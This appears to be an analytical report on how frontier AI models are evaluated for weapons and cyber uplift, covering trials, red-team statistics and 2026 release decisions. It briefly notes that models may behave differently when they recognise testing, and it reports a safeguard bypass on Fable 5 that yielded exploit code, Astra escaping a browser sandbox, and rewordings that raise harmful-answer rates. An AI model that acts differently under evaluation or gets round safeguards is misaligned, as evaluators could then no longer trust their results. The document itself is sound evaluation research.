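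On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The novices' uplift ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues measure it, was 5.4 on this test and 0.79 on the laboratory tasks. The two ratios measure different things, but a developer who had only the test result would have expected models to help far more in the laboratory than they did in the trial.

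The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. The trial gives some support for this, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) worked with SecureBio and the research institute RAND to read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, which may also explain part of the result.

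In the original count, 56 people in the model group had requested the right DNA for the assembly task and 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift.

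The trial is therefore a dated measurement, and repeating it for every release would be impractical. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The proposed solution is to run large trials perhaps twice a year and use them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. This would work only if developers could tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once people have downloaded a model. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models, so the trial gives one result for the whole group. Estimating how benchmark scores relate to uplift would require a separate result for each model.

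### Trials that judge plans

Researchers can study a wider range of weapons if participants only write plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this with 527 non-experts and an unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks from the point of view of an invented attacker with a fixed budget.

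The biological part had 139 participants in three groups. One group of 45 wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it, a second group of 45 never used it, and the other 49 used it from the start. This design makes it possible to measure the model's help in writing a plan separately from its help in improving one. Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

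An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The biological plans didn't meet this standard on any measure, although experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of the biological plans written with its help. The radiological plans did, which at least shows that the method can detect uplift.

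A trial that requires an improvement to pass every check is more likely to miss a real effect, as with the "all" rule in the previous section. Gupta and colleagues also used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. Even the experts' ratings are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

A much smaller trial shows how developers can read too much into a null result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam, a model about to launch, and half used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The developers acknowledge that the trial was small and its result not statistically significant, but still conclude that neither model gives novices material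 help. One Beam user in ten scored above zero, so the true share of novices who would do so with Beam could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial can't show how much either one helped.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main biological result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet with or without models | 5.2% completed the laboratory tasks with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
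| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet with or without models | Accuracy of about 17% with models, 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 | Internet or an unreleased model | No material uplift in expert ratings of plans |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 | Beam or Kimi K3 | Median score of zero in both groups |

### Testing the evaluation on known models

When nearly every participant in an uplift trial scores zero, the model may be unhelpful or the task may be too hard to reveal any help. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations with a positive control, which could be an extra group that gets help known to work, such as coaching from an experienced biologist. When a model is tested on its own, the positive control is a model known to have the dangerous capability, which the evaluation should flag. Evaluators also need safe comparison models, which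 lack the capability and should pass.

Testing only a few such models gives very imprecise estimates of accuracy. If an evaluation flags 8 of 10 positive controls, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If it also passes all 10 safe comparison models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 31%, because an evaluation with that rate would pass ten safe models in a row about one time in 40.

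This uncertainty is large enough to change the release decision. In the running example, with a loss ratio of 100 and a specificity of 0.90, the useful range ends at a base rate of 4.3%. That limit falls to about 1.6% if the sensitivity is 44% and rises to about 23% if the sensitivity is 97%. At a base rate of 5%, the evaluation is useful only if its sensitivity is above about 83%. Ten positive controls are too few to show whether it is. Even 100 would be too few if the evaluation flagged 80 of them, because the interval for sensitivity would run from about 71% to 87%.

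These intervals are also valid only if the controls are independent and resemble the models the developer will have to judge. Ten versions of one model tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Evaluators may also choose controls that are too easy to classify, such as very capable models rather than ones that have only just become dangerous, or old, weak models rather than strong ones that are safe. Using only easy controls would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

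### Detection at different levels of severity

A formal model shows why a single figure for sensitivity can mislead. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, assume that evaluators can place dangers on one scale of severity. The evaluators' estimate of an AI model's true level is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. They also assume that tests never detect a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

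Their key quantity is r(u), the rate at which tests detect a danger at severity u, given that no test has detected a more severe one. Consider a model whose true level y is above the danger threshold y*. Divide the scale between y* and y into small steps of width du. At each step, the tests miss with a probability of about 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these probabilities together and making the steps ever smaller gives

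probability of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y

The chance of a miss therefore falls as the model moves further past the threshold, and it falls faster where testing is better. The next table applies the formula to their illustrative scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The detection rate is 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. In the last two columns, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators hadn't yet built tests for the worst dangers.

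| True severity | Strong throughout | Weak throughout | Strong up to 6 | Weak up to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 | 37% missed | 78% missed | 37% missed | 78% missed |
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 14% | 61% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 22% | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 8% | 9% | 41% |

If every model is tested weakly, a developer that used only level 10 models as positive controls would find a sensitivity of 92%, but the sensitivity for level 6 models is 39%. The 80% sensitivity in the running example must be an average over harmful models of different severity, and it would change if the mix of models changed.

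The last row also shows the effect of neglecting severe dangers. Where testing is strong up to level 6, good tests just above the threshold keep the chance of a miss at about 9%. Where testing is weak, the chance rises from 8% to 41%. But Bova and colleagues find that when evaluators test only for severe dangers, the estimate falls far behind the model's true level before anyone gets a warning. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe capabilities.

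The numbers are illustrative. Real detection rates would be hard to estimate, partly because tests for mild and severe dangers may share faults and miss the same models.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Some misses are due to weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's poor results before it got better tools (see the first section) are an example. Suppose the evaluation in the running example catches 80% of harmful models when elicitation succeeds and none when it fails. If elicitation fails for a quarter of harmful models, sensitivity drops to 60%, and the useful range ends at a base rate of 2.2% instead of 4.3%.

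The result of an uplift trial depends on how well the participants use the model. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. These novices' results may be a fair guide to what a casual user could do, but a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the same models better.

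Evaluators can partly make up for this by giving themselves advantages that the public lacks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators test versions of the model without safety training and train them further on the dangerous task. If evaluators with this access can't get a model to do something, members of the public with restricted access are less likely to manage it. This argument is weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own, because evaluators would need to find the limit of what it can do under any conditions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

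### The assumptions behind a pass

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous capability. Evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm, elicitation must have been adequate, and the test tasks must be good proxies for the dangerous ones. They consider a test task a good proxy if a model that can't do it can't do the dangerous task either.

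This requirement concerns sensitivity. If success on the test task is necessary for causing harm, and elicitation is perfect, the evaluation flags every harmful model. It may also flag many safe ones, because an ability can be necessary for harm without being sufficient. If the task is not necessary, the evaluation may miss dangerous models. For example, assembling DNA by hand may be a poor proxy if an attacker could pay a company to do it, because a model that was no help with the laboratory work might still be dangerous if it could help place the order.

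Developers also use today's evaluations to judge whether the next model will be dangerous, usually by testing for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this:

- Evaluators have considered the routes to harm that future models could exploit.
- The test tasks are good proxies for the precursor abilities.
- The dangerous capability can't develop without those precursors.
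- Evaluators have drawn out the precursor abilities fully.
- The precursors appear early enough, measured in training compute, for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous capability develops.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that improves models, including better data and algorithms as well as more computing power.
- Forecasts based on all this are accurate.

They think developers could, at least in principle, justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, but that nobody can yet justify several of them for models acting on their own. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Applied strictly, this would stop much work on models that are probably safe, so its appeal depends on the loss ratio and on how common one thinks harmful models are. The milder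 requirement to publish the assumptions would be useful at any loss ratio, because once a developer has stated why it expects a proxy to work, outsiders know what evidence would show that it doesn't.

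## What does a test with no harmful outputs show when harm is rare?

Developers often give a model several hundred dangerous requests and report that it produced no harmful answers. This result is about how often one model gives harmful answers, not how common harmful models are. It is very reassuring if a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to one request in ten. But if a dangerous model would do so only once in 100,000 requests, the result shows almost nothing, because such a model would usually pass the test too.

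### The rule of three

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the chance that it gives none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n prompts with no harmful outputs. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the result is called the rule of three. Drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

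AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that answers all of them harmlessly could still have a harm rate as high as about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million harmless answers.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how strongly a clean result favours one harm rate over another. Suppose that a model has either an elevated harm rate, pu, or an acceptable one, ps. The chance of a clean result is (1 − pu)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − ps)ⁿ in the second, so the likelihood ratio is

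[(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]ⁿ

Kaur usually sets ps at half of pu, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm.

If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a model with that rate produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and a model with half that rate does so about 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and the lower rate is again half that, the likelihood ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

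To find how many prompts a developer needs, set the likelihood ratio equal to a target, τ, and take logarithms:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]

When harm is rare, the number of prompts needed is close to −ln τ/(pu − ps), so harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many. The next table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean answers needed to reduce the odds of the elevated rate by a given factor.

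| Elevated harm rate | Twofold reduction | Tenfold reduction | Hundredfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for 1 in 10,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test with no harmful outputs can't halve the odds of any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, since nobody has measured well how often it occurs.

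Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more data than showing that its harm rate is low. About 300 answers, none of them harmful, are enough to put the upper limit on the harm rate at 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### How much evidence a release requires

With a loss ratio of L, a developer should release a model only if the odds of the elevated rate after the test are at most 1/L. A clean result therefore justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is no higher than

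τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The target is then 0.01, so the last column of the table applies, and the regulator needs 915 clean answers if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Even odds would mean that half of all candidate models have the elevated rate. The requirement changes a lot at the lower base rates used in earlier sections. Suppose that every harmful model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, every safe one has half that rate, and the loss ratio is 100:

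| Base rate of harmful models | Clean answers needed for release |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | About 20 |
| 5% | About 3,300 |
| 10% | About 4,800 |
| 50% | About 9,200 |

At a base rate of 1%, the developer is almost indifferent about release before the test, so a few clean answers are enough to change the decision. At 5%, AdvBench has far too few prompts to change it. A pass on the running example's evaluation has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, which is as much evidence as about 3,000 clean answers provide here.

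### Comparing a harm rate with half that rate

A model that gives half as many harmful answers as another would presumably do about half as much harm. So it is odd to call the first model safe and treat releasing the second as 100 times as bad as a delay. A developer worried about catastrophe would more naturally compare a dangerous model with one that almost never gives dangerous help.

Even if the safe model never gives a harmful answer, the number of prompts needed falls only by about half. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean test would still need about 23,000 prompts to reduce the odds tenfold.

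The choice of the safe model's rate matters much more when the test finds a harmful answer. With the original comparison and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer among 520 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.54, and this ratio can't go above 2 however rare the harm is. If the safe model's rate is instead 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer is much stronger evidence than a clean result, with a likelihood ratio of about 60 compared with about 0.6.

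At higher harm rates, a test can be reassuring even if it finds one harmful answer. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, finding one harmful answer among 520 is only 0.15 times as likely at the elevated rate as at the acceptable one (a likelihood ratio of 0.15), because a model with the elevated rate would give about five on average.

### Why similar prompts count for less

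All these calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. A standard approximation for the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is

effective sample size = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts fully. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single prompt.

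Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same group matters when the groups are large. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper limit on the harm rate after a test with no harmful outputs would then rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

The loss can be much larger in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, groups its questions by the rule they come from, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within groups averaged about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions carried as much information as 130 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers language model tests more broadly, found that accounting for such groups could make standard errors up to three times larger, equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the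 questions. Neither result comes from a dangerous-capability evaluation, but evaluators who write 50 versions of the same question about a virus should expect the same problem.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also makes the sample look larger than it is. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which covered 328 prompts with five answers to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can calculate a harm rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users would experience. In nine developer reports, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

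### Whether the test resembles real use

The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that gives harmful answers only to a kind of request the test leaves out can pass any number of test prompts and still do harm often in real use.

Kaur compared the wording of two public test sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a similarity scale, test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real requests. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. The comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

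A small change in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword about 300 harmful requests without trying to get past the safety training. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Testing the original wording thousands of times and finding no harmful answers would not have revealed this risk.

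Testing only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most likely response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. An attacker who can keep asking may therefore get help that a test with one answer per request would miss.

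Reusing real conversations can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method in which OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. This gives a much better sample of ordinary use. But measuring a rare harm this way takes a very large number of conversations, and users of the earlier model may not have tried the attacks that a more capable model would attract.

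### Fixed prompts and expert campaigns

Evaluators can learn much more from each trial if they use a procedure that usually succeeds on dangerous models and usually fails on safe ones. For example, an expert might spend several days trying to get dangerous help from a model, changing tactics after each refusal. In Kaur's illustration, such a campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is acceptably safe. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts would provide the same evidence. If two independent campaigns both fail, the ratio is about 0.012.

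The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends hundreds of messages. Each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, so counting them separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least without anything learned from the first attempt.

Kaur chose 0.9 and 0.1 to show the arithmetic, and they don't describe any real campaign. Evaluators would have to estimate the first figure from positive controls, and ten of these would again be too few. Even if a campaign succeeded on nine of them, its true success rate could be as low as about 56%. At that rate, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that a new model is dangerous. The second figure may be even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires models that evaluators already know to be safe.

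Evaluators often report only an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. This rate alone is of little help in interpreting a failed attack. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous and safe models alike, perhaps because the judge counts harmless textbook facts as dangerous, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1. If it succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one failure in Kaur's first example.

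Attack success rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that studies differ in the attacks they consider, how they judge success and how they combine repeated attempts. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a success rate of 1% if evaluators allow one attempt, but about 39% if they allow 50 and count any success. The researchers liken comparing rates from such different studies to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

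### Measuring rare harms with fewer samples

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can use importance sampling to measure rare harms with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

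Importance sampling avoids Kaur's limit because that limit applies only to ordinary independent samples. But it estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, so evaluators still have to choose the right prompts.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how rare a behaviour is without access to the model's weights. The method finds the prompts with the worst results, generates more prompts near them, and repeats this. If each round keeps the worst 10%, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An ordinary search for failures can find a harmful answer without showing how rare it is. But the paper tests the method only on excessively long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, so it remains unproven for dangerous capabilities.

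A third approach is to extrapolate from the test prompts to a much larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. These assumptions are a serious weakness for predicting deliberate misuse.

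### From one attempt to many

AI agents may attempt a task many times, and the risk then depends on what they lose when they fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 2024 evaluation of two early Gemini models. The evaluators divided a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times at each. Both models failed all 40 attempts.

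Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the 40 failures support this conclusion for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 failures support the conclusion for only 10 attempts.

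Even these figures assume that the agent's chance of success in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier. This assumption would fail if the agent learned from its failures or found a route around a milestone.

### When one success is enough

When a release decision depends on whether a model can do something at all, a single success may be more informative than thousands of failures. If a model produces a working attack and evaluators can reproduce it, earlier refusals don't show that the model lacks the ability. In Kaur's analysis, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a success from a model without the capability. If ε is 5%, the ratio is 20. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the probability that the model has the capability to about 17%. That is more than enough to justify withholding the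 model if the loss ratio is 100, assuming that any model with the capability is harmful. Evaluators would need a lower ε to be nearly certain, which they could get by, for example, having an independent expert check that the attack works.

Kaur also argues that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this question, however many prompts the test includes. This is true only if the test would rarely reveal the capability in a model that has it. If expert campaigns succeed on nearly every positive control and almost never on safe models, a failed campaign is good evidence that a new model lacks the capability. This assumes that the new model is no better at hiding the capability than the controls were.

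## Have evaluations changed releases, and can later outcomes show whether they helped?

Developers' statements from 2025 and 2026 describe several releases that changed after an evaluation. In most of them, the developer added safeguards, limited access or delayed the launch, and the public still got some version of the model. Showing that these changes prevented harm is much harder, because when a developer withholds a model, no one can observe whether releasing it would have caused harm.

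### Nine models from 2025 and 2026

This table is not a census. Developers rarely explain an uneventful launch, so unusual cases are over-represented.

| Model | What happened | Was an evaluation result the stated reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Released to the public | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Released with added safeguards | Yes, for the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Restricted to selected partners | Yes, a jump in capabilities |
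| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Released with added safeguards, then suspended for 19 days | Partly for the safeguards; the suspension followed a reported way round them |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Restricted to selected partners, then suspended | Partly, as for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July 2026) | Limited preview, then released with added safeguards | Yes for the safeguards, no for the preview |
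| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August 2026) | Restricted to vetted users | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Delayed, then released with added safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Held back | OpenAI said only that it "didn't quite meet the bar" |

A company's stated reason for restricting a model may not be its only one. It might also be restricting the model because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, or because of government pressure.

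Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but added them because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Similarly, in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. A year later it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards tailored to each model.

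Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. According to a reader's comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic also wrote in the card that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The results apparently changed the release without triggering any formal rule, so a count of crossed thresholds would miss this case.

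OpenAI limited GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users because it had weaker safeguards, although no capability threshold required the restriction. OpenAI built the model from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and trained it to refuse fewer risky requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI rated both models High, below Critical, and that OpenAI's framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it.

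### The Astra delay

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an evaluation changing a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described delays to parts of the model's development and release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch.

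The public benchmark, ExploitBench, probably contributed less to this rating than the other tests. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

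It is still hard to say how much of the delay the evaluation caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other OpenAI models. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the break-in. It also did not publish an original launch date to compare with the actual one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the release timing as unclear even before the announcement.

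### The US government steps in

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

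The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

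If that is right, the demonstration is almost no evidence about whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already available. It was better evidence about the safeguards, which had failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

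Anthropic has an interest in this argument, though more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar one in an open letter. The government's side is harder to assess because the government disclosed no specific threat. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites an anonymous White House official who called export controls a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, it said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, but these conditions did not include a test result.

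The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners on 26 June, then released the model broadly on 9 July. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its author, Adam Conner, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers review before release reasonable in principle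 but wants public thresholds like those the government has long set for encryption exports. Without such thresholds, nobody outside the government can tell which evaluation results would change its decision.

### What share of models do developers release?

The nine entries in the table represent seven underlying models or model families, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as do GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Developers eventually released some version of five of the seven to the public, a selection ratio of 0.71. This is probably lower than the ratio for the industry because the table favours unusual cases. Adding the eight publicly available models that Anthropic tested against the Amazon report raises the ratio to 13 out of 15, or 0.87. Neither sample is representative, but both ratios are consistent with developers releasing most of their models.

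A high selection ratio limits what an evaluation can add by blocking releases, as Taylor and Russell showed for hiring. But it understates the effect of evaluations that mainly change safeguards. At most one of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was released to the public without added safeguards, so counting only such releases gives a ratio of at most 0.14 in this small and unusual group.

Safeguards can greatly change what users get from a model, and a count of releases doesn't capture that difference. The Next Web reports an OpenAI measure of how often models complete advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%.

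The ratio also leaves out delays and partial limits. Astra counts as released, although OpenAI initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Nor does the ratio show whether evaluations caused the safeguards. Developers might have added many of these safeguards without a new evaluation, simply because each model was clearly stronger than the last.

### Why the released models give a misleading picture

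Suppose the developer in the table of 100 invented models releases the 83 that pass and withholds the 17 that the evaluation flags. Years later, two of the released models have caused serious harm. The observed harmful share is 2 in 83, or 2.4%, although the true base rate is 10%.

The evaluation stopped eight of ten harmful models, but it also looks useless. The two it passed are the only ones now known to be harmful, so it appears to have caught none. The eight it stopped look just like the nine safe models it flagged by mistake, because none of those 17 caused any harm.

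A worthless test could have produced the same outcomes. Imagine an evaluation that flags 17 models in 100 at random, in a world where about 2.4% of candidates are harmful:

| | Accurate evaluation | Random evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful models among 100 candidates | 10 | About 2.4 |
| Harmful models withheld | 8 | About 0.4 |
| Harmful models released | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful share of releases | 2.4% | 2.4% |

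A critic can therefore misuse the low rate of harm as evidence that the developer withheld 17 models for nothing, and a supporter can misuse it as evidence that the evaluation works. More years of the same data would not settle the argument, because the two explanations differ only in how much harm the withheld models would have caused.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have a similar problem when they measure the accuracy of a screening test. They may need a biopsy to confirm whether a patient has the disease, and they are much more likely to order one after a positive result. The patients who get biopsies are then not a representative sample of those who took the test. The resulting error is called verification bias.

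Suppose that 1,000 patients take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 80 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. If doctors biopsy all 170 patients with positive results but only a tenth of the 830 with negative results, they find about 2 of the 20 cases that the test missed. Among patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to have caught 80 of 82 cases, a sensitivity of 98%. Its specificity seems to be only 47%, because most of the healthy patients it cleared never had a biopsy.

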